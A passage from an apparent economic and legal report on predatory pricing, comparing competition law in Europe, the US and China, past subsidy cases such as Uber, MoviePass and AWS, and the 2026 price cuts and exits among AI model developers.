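The European rule also has a weakness, because it rests on the claim in *AKZO* that a dominant company has no reason to sell below variable cost except to eliminate competitors. Learning by doing, switching costs and advertising can all make such prices profitable even if every rival survives. The Commission can allow for some of this by counting advertising revenue and accepting objective justifications, but the company has to make the case.

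Proof of later profits would not distinguish these motives either, because a seller that relies on switching costs also expects to earn more later. The first step of the American inquiry is more useful because it tests whether the price could drive out or discipline a rival. A court could apply this step to AI without forecasting prices several years ahead, when today's models will be obsolete.

### China's overlapping rules

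China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids a dominant company from selling below cost without a legitimate reason. A company with at least half of the market is presumed dominant, though it can rebut this. Rules issued in 2023 by China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, make average variable cost the main measure of cost and allow the authority to consider how a platform's costs in different markets are connected. The rules also treat promoting a new product for a reasonable period as a justification, which would suit a developer that releases new models every few months. The law does not separately require proof of recoupment.

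The amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since 15 October 2025, forbids platforms from using their pricing rules to force merchants to sell below cost. A cloud marketplace might break this rule if it made independent companies sell model access at a loss, but a developer would not break it just by choosing a low price for its own model.

China's Pricing Law of 1997 also applies to companies that are not dominant. It bans selling below cost to squeeze out competitors or monopolise a market, with exceptions for some goods, such as perishable and surplus ones. In July 2025 the country's economic planning agency and market regulator published a draft revision for public comment, intended to clarify the criteria for illegal below-cost selling. The draft was part of a campaign against "involution", or competition so intense that companies undercut one another without lasting gain. Until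 a revision takes effect, the 1997 wording applies. It could cover a price war among Chinese developers that individually lack market power, but an authority would still have to prove that a company sold below cost and meant to remove its competitors.

### Competition cases about AI

The European investigations of AI in 2025 concerned conduct other than below-cost pricing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists one into Meta's policy on other companies' chatbots in WhatsApp and another into Google's use of online content for AI. In the United States, consumers sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that its exclusive cloud contract with OpenAI had restricted the supply of compute and made ChatGPT more expensive.

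## What happened after earlier platform subsidies

People who expect AI prices to rise often point to Uber, which charged little while investors covered its losses, then raised fares. Uber became profitable only in 2023, after losing about $33 billion. MoviePass sold cinema tickets below cost and went bankrupt. Microsoft gave away its web browser and never needed to charge for it. These cases and three others differ in who paid for the low prices, how much they lost, which competitors left, and how prices and profits changed afterwards.

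### Uber and Lyft

Uber raised about $24 billion from private investors before it went public in 2019, according to Wansley and Weinstein. It gave passengers discounts and free trips, and paid drivers bonuses for completing a set number of rides. Such subsidies help a new two-sided service attract both groups, but Wansley and Weinstein argue that Uber kept them up long after it had enough passengers and drivers.

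Uber's operating losses totaled about $12 billion from 2014 to 2018. By the end of 2022 its accumulated deficit, meaning its past net losses minus any profits, was $32.8 billion. *Can Uber Ever Deliver?* (Horan, 2023), a series by a longstanding critic of the company, puts the losses from continuing operations at $33.3 billion. Cheap rides account for only part of the deficit. It also includes a $7 billion fall in 2022 in the value of Uber's shares in other companies and much of the more than $2.5 billion Uber spent on a self-driving car project it later abandoned.

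Taxi companies suffered most. In New York City, ride-hailing trips overtook yellow taxi trips in December 2016 and outnumbered them three to one by March 2019. Several leading taxi companies went bankrupt. Regulators in most cities fixed taxi fares, so taxis could not match price cuts. Some cities also limited the number of taxis, which had kept fares high. Taxis would therefore probably have lost some customers even to a competitor whose prices covered its full costs.

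Lyft could respond to Uber's subsidies because it had venture capital too. Uber tracked drivers who worked for both companies and offered them bonuses to stay away from Lyft. It told investors in its prospectus that it would generally match competitors' incentives "even if it results in a negative margin". Lyft lost $978 million on its operations in the year before it went public, but it survived. Uber's share of the American market fell from over 90% in early 2015 to about 76% in 2023, and Lyft had the rest.

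Wansley and Weinstein cite a press figure that the price of a ride on Uber and Lyft rose 92% between January 2018 and July 2021, or about 20% a year. The period ends during a driver shortage after the pandemic, so the figure may overstate the lasting increase. Despite the higher fares, Uber made an operating loss of $1.83 billion in 2022.

Uber made its first full-year operating profit, $1.11 billion, in 2023 (City AM, *Uber reports first ever full-year operating profit*). The profit grew to $2.8 billion in 2024 and $5.6 billion in 2025 (Uber, 2026). Dividing the figures in Uber's accounts by its gross bookings, which are everything customers pay, including the drivers' share, shows where the improvement came from.

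| Per $100 of gross bookings | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's revenue | $27.60 | $26.90 |
| Cost of revenue | $17.00 | $16.20 |
| All other operating costs | $12.20 | $7.80 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.60 | +$2.90 |

Most of Uber's recovery after 2022 came from spreading overheads, such as marketing, research and administration, over more trips. Its bookings grew by 68% while its overheads grew by 8%. Uber did not keep a larger share of what customers paid, and the average ride or delivery cost them $13.88 in the last quarter of 2022 and $14.10 in the last quarter of 2025. That average combines rides with food deliveries and covers many countries, so fares in the United States could still have risen.

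The evidence on drivers' pay is mixed. Fortune (2023) reports that a "meaningful reduction" in driver bonuses raised Uber's profits in late 2022. In one quarter in late 2023, drivers and couriers earned $17.2 billion, including tips. Total earnings and the number of trips had both grown by 24% in a year, so pay per trip stayed at about $6.60. Hourly pay can still fall if drivers wait longer between passengers. In 2025, Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford examined 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. They found that average earnings, adjusted for inflation but before drivers' costs, fell from over £22 an hour to about £19 after Uber began varying its prices and pay by algorithm in 2023. The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical.

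Uber's operating profits have not yet repaid its investors as a group for its earlier losses. If investors required a return of 10% a year on the $33 billion lost by the end of 2022, and all of Uber's operating profit since then went toward repaying them, Uber would still owe about $34 billion at the end of 2025, because the required return would have used up three years of profit. Uber's accumulated deficit has fallen to $10.6 billion, but about half of that fall comes from tax adjustments. Uber recorded $11.4 billion of these gains in 2024 and 2025 because it now expects to earn enough to use its old losses to reduce future tax bills.

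Uber's early investors profited before the company recovered. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, invested $9 million in 2011 and had made about $5.8 billion by the time Uber went public. Lyft's recovery has been weaker than Uber's. Lyft lost roughly $10 billion before its first annual net profit, which was about $23 million in 2024. Its operations still lost money that year, and the profit came from interest on its cash.

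### Didi's two mergers

In China, mergers ended the price wars between ride-hailing companies. Didi Dache, backed by the internet company Tencent, and Kuaidi Dache, backed by its rival Alibaba, spent heavily on discounts for passengers and bonuses for drivers in 2014. They merged in February 2015. Uber was then trying to enter the same cities, and its chief executive said in early 2016 that it was losing more than $1 billion a year in China. In August 2016 Didi bought Uber's Chinese business by giving Uber and its local investors a 20% stake in Didi.

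Didi now had most of the market, but it did not quickly become profitable. Meituan, a food delivery company, began offering rides in Shanghai in 2018, and other competitors followed. Didi's 2021 prospectus showed a net loss of about $1.6 billion for 2020, although its Chinese ride business was by then profitable if some costs were excluded. Soon after Didi went public, Chinese regulators barred it from signing up new users because of how it handled data, and in 2022 they fined it about $1.2 billion. Didi made a small annual profit in 2023.

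Uber accepted shares in Didi rather than fight a long price war, but the shares were a risky way to recoup its spending. Uber recorded a $1 billion loss on the stake in 2022 and a $443 million gain in 2023.

### Amazon and Diapers.com

Amazon used money from the rest of its business to fund a price war against Quidsi, a smaller online retailer. Quidsi sold baby products on Diapers.com and had started Soap.com for household goods. In internal documents cited in a 2020 House Judiciary Committee report on competition in digital markets, Amazon called Diapers.com its "#1 short term competitor" in 2009 and complained that the site kept pressure on its prices.

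Bloomberg's *Amazon Emails Show Effort to Weaken Diapers.com Before Buying It* quotes Amazon executive Doug Herrington, who wrote that the company needed to match Quidsi's prices "no matter what the cost". According to documents described by GeekWire, the resulting plan included the lowest diaper prices on the market and free membership of Amazon's Prime delivery service for new mothers. Herrington expected that weakening Quidsi's diaper business would also slow the growth of its other site, Soap.com. Amazon was therefore protecting its sales of many other products, and it could recover its losses through those sales even if it never made money on diapers.

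The committee found that Amazon was willing to lose more than $200 million on diapers in a single month. That may overstate the actual losses, which Quidsi's executives put at about $100 million over three months, according to Brad Stone's history of Amazon, *The Everything Store* (2013). Amazon bought Quidsi for about $540 million in late 2010, and the Federal Trade Commission investigated the purchase but did not challenge it.

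What customers paid afterwards is harder to establish. At a 2020 hearing, Representative Mary Gay Scanlon accused Amazon of raising diaper prices once the competitor was gone, but neither the committee's account of the purchase nor the press reports include a price series. Amazon closed Diapers.com in 2017, saying that it was unprofitable. The price war did not keep Quidsi's co-founder Marc Lore out of the market. He started another online shop, Jet.com, and sold it to Walmart in 2016 for about $3.3 billion.

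### Internet Explorer and Netscape

Microsoft could afford to give away Internet Explorer because it earned its money from Windows. *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026) reports that three-quarters of internet users adopted Netscape's browser within four months of its launch in December 1994. Microsoft released its own browser, included it free with Windows and made it harder for Netscape to reach customers. By 1996 Internet Explorer was only slightly worse than Netscape's browser.

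Microsoft gave its browser away. An extra copy cost almost nothing to produce, so a price of zero was close to marginal cost, and Microsoft's main expense was development. Netscape also had to pay for development, but it had no Windows profits to cover it. Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, said, "Our business model works even if all Internet software is free." AOL agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998.

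Microsoft did not need to charge for its browser later, because removing Netscape protected Windows sales, which were far larger than anything a browser could earn. Developers could have built programs for a browser that ran on many operating systems, making Windows less important. Courts later found that Microsoft had broken the law, mainly by restricting Netscape's distribution through computer makers and internet providers. Offering a free browser may not have been enough to displace Netscape without that control over distribution.

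Firefox appeared in 2004 and Google's Chrome in 2008, and by about 2012 Chrome had overtaken Internet Explorer. New browsers remained free, so users never paid the higher prices that are supposed to follow predatory pricing, though they may have gone several years without better browsers.

### MoviePass

In August 2017 MoviePass began charging $9.95 a month for up to one cinema ticket a day. It paid most cinemas the full price of each ticket, which averaged about $9 in the US. MoviePass kept about a dollar from a subscriber who went once a month and lost about $17 on one who went three times. People who liked going to the cinema were the most likely to join, and MoviePass had more than 3 million subscribers in under a year.

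MoviePass's parent, Helios and Matheson, kept selling new shares to fund the subsidy, so its public shareholders paid for it. Helios and Matheson lost about $127 million in the second quarter of 2018. MoviePass hoped to sell data about its users and to persuade cinemas to share their income from tickets and snacks, but the large chains had little reason to agree. AMC, the largest, started its own subscription that June. Filling an otherwise empty seat costs AMC much less than the full-price ticket MoviePass had to buy, and AMC also keeps the profit on popcorn.

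MoviePass had attracted subscribers with unlimited films, and they left after it limited which films they could see and how often. The service closed in September 2019, and its parent filed for bankruptcy in January 2020. A co-founder bought the name and restarted the service in 2022, with credits that limit how much each subscriber can watch.

### Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, shows that a company can cut prices for years without running up losses it must recover later. AWS began renting out storage and computing power in 2006. It announced more than 40 price cuts by 2014 and more than 100 by the early 2020s. When Amazon first reported AWS's results separately, in April 2015, the business had an operating margin of 17%. Until then, many people had assumed it was losing money. In 2024 AWS made an operating profit of $39.8 billion on revenue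 of $107.6 billion, a margin of 37%.

AWS could lower its prices because its costs fell. Each generation of chips and storage did more for the same money, and as AWS grew, it could buy in bulk and keep its machines busier. HP closed its public cloud in January 2016, and Rackspace stopped competing with AWS and began managing it for customers. Microsoft and Google stayed in the market because they could also build at AWS's scale. AWS is evidence that falling prices can go with high margins, but it doesn't show that Amazon never sold below cost, because any early losses remain unknown.

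### The cases side by side

| Case | Who paid | Losses | Who left | Prices and profits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Venture investors, then shareholders | About $33 billion by 2022 | Many taxi companies and Sidecar, but not Lyft | Fares up 92% from 2018 to mid-2021; operating profits from 2023 |
| Didi | Tencent, Alibaba and other investors | $1.6 billion in 2020 alone | Kuaidi and Uber China, by merger | Losses for years, then a small profit in 2023 |
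| Amazon against Quidsi | Amazon's other sales | About $100 million over three months by Quidsi's estimate; Amazon was willing to lose more than $200 million in one | Quidsi, by sale | No measured change in diaper prices; Diapers.com closed in 2017 |
| Internet Explorer | Windows profits | Development costs | Netscape | Browser stayed free; Windows sales protected |
| MoviePass | Stock-market shareholders | $127 million in one quarter | MoviePass itself | Bankruptcy |
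| Amazon Web Services | Unclear; profitable when first reported | None published | HP and others | Prices fell; margin of 37% in 2024 |

Only Uber comes close to the popular story, in which low prices are followed by fewer competitors and then by higher prices and profits, though its main direct competitor survived.

### What separated recovery from failure

Switching providers was easy in ride-hailing and harder in cloud computing. A passenger can compare Uber and Lyft in seconds, and many drivers work for both, so Uber could not easily charge more while Lyft was still discounting, and both had to stop discounting at about the same time. A company that has built its software around AWS would have to move its data and rewrite some of that software if it left.

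Whether a company's advantages of scale are local or global determines where a newcomer can enter. More ride-hailing drivers in Chicago don't help a passenger in Boston, so a competitor can enter one city at a time, as Meituan did in Shanghai. Uber had to defend each city separately. In cloud computing and browsers, the advantages are mostly global because the same software serves customers everywhere. The developer can spread the cost of that software over all its customers, but a newcomer has to pay it before competing at all.

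Higher prices are hard to sustain when competitors can easily enter or return to a market. Wansley and Weinstein describe how WeWork, which rented desks by the month, opened beside competitors and undercut them until one had to lower its price from $550 a desk to $350. But anyone could lease an office and buy furniture, so WeWork couldn't keep new competitors out once it raised prices.

Variable cost matters most when a company subsidizes use rather than joining. AWS's cost per unit fell until its low prices were profitable. MoviePass paid for every ticket, so its costs rose as it grew. Uber's cost of revenue barely fell as a share of bookings, and it has always had to leave most of the fare to the driver, which self-driving cars were supposed to change. Uber recovered anyway because growth spread its large overheads over more bookings. MoviePass could not recover this way because it lost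 money on each active subscriber.

A company can also recover the cost of a subsidy from a different product, as the Internet Explorer and Quidsi cases show. This works even if the subsidised product never makes a profit and new competitors keep appearing, as long as those competitors do not threaten the main business.

### The problem with famous examples

Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often subsidies pay off. Uber is famous because it became large, and MoviePass because it failed spectacularly. Case studies rarely cover start-ups that sold below cost for a year and then closed quietly, or those whose introductory discounts worked and ended without complaint.

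The record looks worse for later investors when it includes two less famous cases from Wansley and Weinstein, WeWork and Bird. WeWork raised more than $12 billion and reached a private valuation of $47 billion in 2019. It was worth less than $2 billion by 2023 and filed for bankruptcy that November, but Benchmark had already sold shares for $315.5 million, about 15 times its investment. Bird put large numbers of rental scooters in cities and charged $1 plus 10 to 15 cents a minute, while wear and damage took about a quarter of the revenue from each ride. Lime soon used its own investors' money to offer lower prices, and Bird filed for bankruptcy in December 2023.

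These examples have their own bias, because Wansley and Weinstein chose them to illustrate a theory of predation. They can show how a subsidy succeeds or fails, but not how likely either result is. A fair test of that would follow every company that sold below cost in a given year.

### How well the conditions carry over to AI

The clearest difference from the browser war, as Chan and colleagues point out, is the cost of use. Microsoft could give away a million more browsers for almost nothing, but an AI developer has to pay for every answer it gives away. A free or flat-rate AI product therefore has some of MoviePass's problem, since its heaviest users cost the most. The problem is milder for AI developers because they can lower the cost of an answer with better chips and software, while MoviePass could not lower ticket prices.

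AWS is a good comparison if customers keep buying the same level of AI ability, which gets cheaper to provide each year. The comparison is weaker if they move to each new model and give it longer tasks, because the cost of serving each customer can then rise even as the cost per token falls. AWS also did not have to replace its main product every few months to keep its customers.

Consumers look more like Uber's passengers in how easily they can switch. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from early 2026 that one in five AI users had more than one AI app, and they argue that people have more reason to combine chatbots than browsers because chatbots have different strengths. They expect this to make a single winner less likely. Businesses have higher switching costs and are closer to AWS's customers, so a developer may be able to recover an introductory discount from an employer but not from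 a casual user.

Economies of scale in AI are mostly global. A developer can sell a trained model in any country where it has permission and enough compute, so a newcomer cannot start with one city as a ride service can. The AI market therefore favours large sellers more than ride-hailing did. But re-entry may be faster than in browsers, where six years passed between Netscape's sale and the launch of Firefox. Chan and colleagues argue that a fairly small group of researchers holds much of the knowledge needed to build a frontier model, and that they can leave and start again. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Unlike a team writing a browser, researchers who do this still need a great deal of money for compute.

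Google is the developer best placed to repeat Microsoft's strategy, because it can pay for cheap AI from its search profits and add Gemini to products people already use. But its costs would grow with every user it attracted, and unlike Microsoft, it would be subsidising a product that may replace some of the searches that fund it.

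## The 2026 price cuts, company exits and mergers

OpenAI and Anthropic cut metered prices on most of their main models between July and November 2026, in one case by 80%. Models became cheaper to run over the same months, and rivals offered cheaper substitutes. Neither company publishes what each model costs to run, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the new prices were below that cost. The best-known company exits came earlier and mostly had other causes.

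### Prices from June to November

Prices in the table are in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is text that the model has already processed in an earlier request.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 30 | 0.50 | Same as GPT-5.5 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 6 | 0.10 | New small model |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Introductory price, permanent from 10 August |
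| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.50 | Input and output same as Opus 4.8 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 | Down 80% |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 20 | 0.40 | Promotion lasting at least three months |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 50 | 0.25 | Cached input down 75% from Fable 5 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 | 1.00 | New top model |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | Down 20% from Opus 5; cached input down 60% |
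| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Half the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | Half the July price or less |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.10 | Cached input down 50% from GPT-6 Sol |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 | 0.40 | Down 20% from GPT-6 Astra; cached input down 60% |

Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, collected the prices up to September from the companies' announcements. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* confirm the prices of those two models. Willison (2026) gives the November prices in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* and adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also costs $8 and $40.

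The cuts started from high prices. In April, OpenAI had priced GPT-5.5 at twice the price of GPT-5.4, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pricing Doubles to $5/$30 per 1M Tokens*, so GPT-6 Sol's input price of $2 is only 20% below GPT-5.4's $2.50. The input price of OpenAI's most capable model rose from $5 in June to $10 in early September, then fell to $8 in November. But the price of a given level of ability fell quickly. Less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly matching it at a fifth of the price.

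A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower bill. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same price per token, because it used more tokens. Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many models, found that the average cost per token on its service fell to 43% of its April level by October. Total spending still rose, according to Woolf.

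### Why cached input dominates a coding agent's bill

A coding agent sends the model the whole conversation so far with each request. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) explains that the system saves the intermediate calculations for text it has already processed and reuses them if the next request begins with the same text. The seller avoids most of the repeated work and charges much less for the reused tokens.

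Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and makes 100 requests. Each request adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, of which the model writes 400. Anthropic charges slightly more than the normal input price to store new text in the cache.

| 100-request task | Tokens | Cost with Opus 5 | Cost with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 11.68 million | $5.84 | $2.34 |
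| New input | 0.22 million | $1.36 | $1.09 |
| Output | 0.04 million | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Total | 11.94 million | $8.20 | $4.23 |

Cached input makes up 98% of the tokens and 71% of the Opus 5 bill. In a 30-request task, it would be only 47% of the bill, because the agent has less history to reread. The cut in the cached price therefore matters most to customers with long-running agents.

Woolf's estimate that cached input accounts for 96% to 99% of coding agents' spending on tokens is more plausible as a share of the tokens themselves. *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's weaker claim that cached input makes up most of the cost of agentic and coding work. If cached input were 97% of a typical bill, the price changes from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would alone have cut that bill by 59%. Anthropic estimates a saving of only 40% on typical workloads, and that includes the effect of using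 fewer tokens.

### How one seller's price moves another's

A seller can charge as much as its rival's price plus whatever the customer would pay to get better results and avoid switching. If a rival charges $2 for a task, the seller's better results are worth an extra $1 to the customer, and switching would cost the customer 50 cents per task, the seller can charge up to $3.50. If the rival cuts its price to $1, the seller can charge only $2.50, even though the seller's own costs haven't changed.

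Many programmers can easily switch models. Woolf notes that they can do so by changing one setting in a coding tool, or the model name in a request sent through a service such as OpenRouter.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have watched each other closely. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported on 11 June that OpenAI was considering price cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 launched about 90 minutes apart, according to The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026). Anthropic charged 5% of the normal input price for cached text on Opus 5.5, while OpenAI charged 10% on GPT-6 Sol. A week later, OpenAI lowered this rate to 5% with GPT-6.1 Sol.

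Google may be raising its prices to match Anthropic's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reports that Google's introductory rates for Gemini 4 Argon were due to rise on 1 December to $4 for input and $20 for output, the same as Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5.

### Cheaper inference

OpenAI attributed its July cuts to efficiency. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs on the chips, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. OpenAI also improved a small model that drafts several tokens at a time for the main model to check, making token generation over 15% more efficient. If both gains applied to the whole cost of inference, they would reduce it by about 30% (0.80 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70). OpenAI says it also saved money by distributing requests better among chips, but gives no figure.

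Savings of 30% cannot by themselves explain a price cut of 80%, but the new price could still cover the cost of inference if Luna's original margin was high. Luna now charges 20 cents for every dollar of its original price. After savings of 30%, that covers inference only if inference originally cost about 29 cents or less, though this limit would be higher if the unmeasured savings were large. If inference originally cost 57 cents, OpenAI's average for 2025, it would now cost 40 cents, twice the new price.

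Anthropic similarly said that the price of Opus 5.5 reflects the model's lower compute needs compared with Opus 5. Anthropic was short of compute in the third quarter, so it had reason to move customers to Opus 5.5 and little reason to cut prices to fill idle chips.

### Pressure from rivals

Efficiency does not explain which prices OpenAI cut. The company measured its July savings on Sol, but *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) announced price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for the mid-range Terra, and none for Sol. Luna faced the cheapest substitutes. Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have compared poorly with DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task.

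The 100-request task above would have cost $1.68 with Luna at launch, 34 cents after the July cut and 16 cents with GPT-6 Luna in September. At the prices DeepSeek set for V4 Flash in April, the same tokens would cost about 7 cents, mainly because DeepSeek charges so little for cached input.

Three stronger models came out within eight days in July, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*: Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, SpaceX's Grok 4.5 (at less than half the price of Opus 4.8) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In August, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) linked the cut to competition from Anthropic and Chinese models.

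Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, too late to have caused any of these cuts. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Ergo may hold down the next round of prices for work that does not need the best model.

### Deliberate sale below cost

Both causes could have operated at once, with greater efficiency lowering the cost of inference and competition forcing the companies to pass on the savings. If a company had deliberately sold below cost, customers might have seen the same price, but its internal figures would have been different.

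| Cause | Evidence that would support it | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper inference | Cost per token falls about as much as price, so the margin holds | OpenAI reports savings of 20% and over 15%, far less than Luna's price cut |
| Pressure from rivals | Cuts follow rivals' launches and fall on products with close substitutes; the margin shrinks but stays positive | Luna's price fell first and furthest; OpenAI matched Anthropic's discount on cached input |
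| Deliberate sale below cost | Each extra token adds to the loss, and internal plans accept this to gain customers or weaken rivals | No published cost or internal plan for any one model |

The most useful evidence would be the inference cost of each model just before and after a price cut, including the cost of any extra capacity. Independent hosts' prices are a partial substitute, because a host with no other business cannot sell below the cost of inference for long. The comparison works only for models that need similar amounts of compute, and OpenAI does not publish Luna's size.

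A later price rise would be weak evidence that a developer had been selling below cost, since higher demand or chip prices might also explain it. Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent instead of raising it.

New model prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is about 3.4% of what third-quarter revenue would have been if customers had bought the same amount at the old prices. A price cut of this size lowers an 85% inference margin by only about half a percentage point.

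The $600 million is slightly more than Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter, but lower prices probably brought in some sales, so Anthropic might not have broken even at higher prices. The figure also includes only nine days of Opus 5.5, so the fourth quarter will be a better test of the September cuts.

### China's 2024 price war

Chinese developers had fought a faster price war two years earlier. In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Zhipu and ByteDance cut their prices within about ten days. Alibaba then reduced the input price of one model by 97%, and within hours Baidu made two smaller models free. Tencent also made a small model free.

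All three causes may have been present. In an interview that July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said V2's price was slightly above its cost, which a more efficient design had lowered. He thought the large companies had higher costs and were losing money to match DeepSeek's price. Liang had an interest in describing rivals this way, but Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also sold cloud computing, so they could gain from cheap models even if they sold them at a loss.

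Some smaller developers later stopped building frontier models. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training very large models around the start of 2025 and moved towards business software, some of it built on DeepSeek's models. Baichuan concentrated on medicine. Low prices made it harder for them to earn back the cost of training, but the quality of DeepSeek's free models gave them a separate reason to stop. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI remained, and Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so the market did not shrink to only the companies that could afford the largest losses.

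### Smaller developers and hosts

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, complained in 2024 that "price dumping" was making selling model access a "zero margin business", according to OODA Loop. OpenAI and Google had cut their prices, and Meta was giving its models away. Small developers have fewer sales over which to spread training costs.

If training costs $500 million and a large developer sells 1,000 trillion tokens, it must charge 50 cents per million tokens above its inference cost to recover the training cost. A rival with the same training cost and a tenth of the sales must charge $5 above. If the market price is $2 above inference cost, the large developer makes a large profit, but the small one recovers less than half its training cost. Prices above every seller's average variable cost can therefore drive small developers out.

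Hosts of open-weight models have no training costs to recover, but they have little room to cut prices. Newer models may also cost them more to run. Big Technology notes that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is expensive to serve. New input to GPT-6 Luna now costs less than DeepSeek charged for new input to V4 Flash in April, so hosts can no longer assume that an open-weight model will be cheaper for every task.

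### Companies that buy from a competitor

Lower metered prices help companies that build applications on other developers' models. Gavin Baker, an investor quoted by Big Technology, argues that lower margins for model developers are good for every other part of the AI industry, including software.

Price cuts help an application company less when its supplier sells a competing application. When OpenAI cut the metered prices of Luna and Terra, it also made using them count less against subscribers' allowances. If a supplier halves its metered price and doubles the usage included in its own $200 plan, a company such as Cursor still pays as much as before to match the plan's full allowance.

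A supplier can also refuse to sell. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service. Google's and OpenAI's bans are narrower and cover the use of their services or outputs to develop competing models. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy, and later OpenAI itself. Anthropic blocked xAI in January 2026.

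Brookings considers such refusals less harmful as long as application companies can switch to equally capable models, including open-weight ones from China. They would matter more if all the leading developers refused at once. By early 2026, Cursor still had about the same share of the coding-tool market as Claude Code or Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, and the three together had more than 70%.

### Exits and hiring deals

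In four well-known deals, a large company hired a start-up's leaders and paid to license its technology instead of buying the whole business. The fee gives the start-up's investors some of their money back.

| Company | What happened | Main causes | Part played by prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024 and paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence | Its Pi chatbot was free and had no established source of revenue | Indirect: free rivals made it hard to charge |
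| Adept | Amazon hired its chief executive and part of its team in June 2024 | The cost of training its own models | Little evidence |
| Character.AI | Google hired its founders in August 2024 in a deal worth about $2.7 billion | The cost of training, and Google's wish to rehire its former researchers | Little evidence |
| Windsurf | Google paid about $2.4 billion in July 2025 to hire its leaders and license its technology; Cognition bought the rest | The collapse of OpenAI's $3 billion offer | Substantial: it reportedly lost money serving customers |

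Adept said its original plan would have meant spending much of its time raising money for models. Character.AI said after its deal that it would make more use of other companies' models. Both therefore gave up some or all of the training that a frontier developer must repeat every few months. Nothing suggests that either would have stayed at the frontier if access to rivals' models had cost more.

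Character.AI's later failure also had a more obvious cause than price. Futurism reported that the company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors.

Windsurf is closer to the pattern that critics of low prices describe. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that the company had been spending more to run its product than it charged, while competing with its supplier's own coding tool. Losing direct access to Claude made its position worse. But Google and OpenAI were both willing to pay billions for it, so its investors still received a payout.

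These deals can reduce competition even if no one planned a price war. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring from Inflection counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. A regulator that looks at each deal separately may miss the gradual movement of researchers to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which can all pay for training with money from their other businesses.

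### Has the market become more concentrated?

The latest broad estimate of business spending on models is for the end of 2025, before the price cuts. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that 40% of the spending went to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI and 21% to Google, according to Brookings. Menlo's figures for 2023 were 12% for Anthropic, 50% for OpenAI and 7% for Google.

The three companies' combined share rose from 69% to 88%, but the leader's share fell from 50% to 40%. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. For these three companies alone, the total barely changed, from 2,693 in 2023 to 2,770 in 2025. The 2023 American merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Business spending was therefore concentrated before the 2026 cuts, and it has moved from one dominant seller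 to three large ones.

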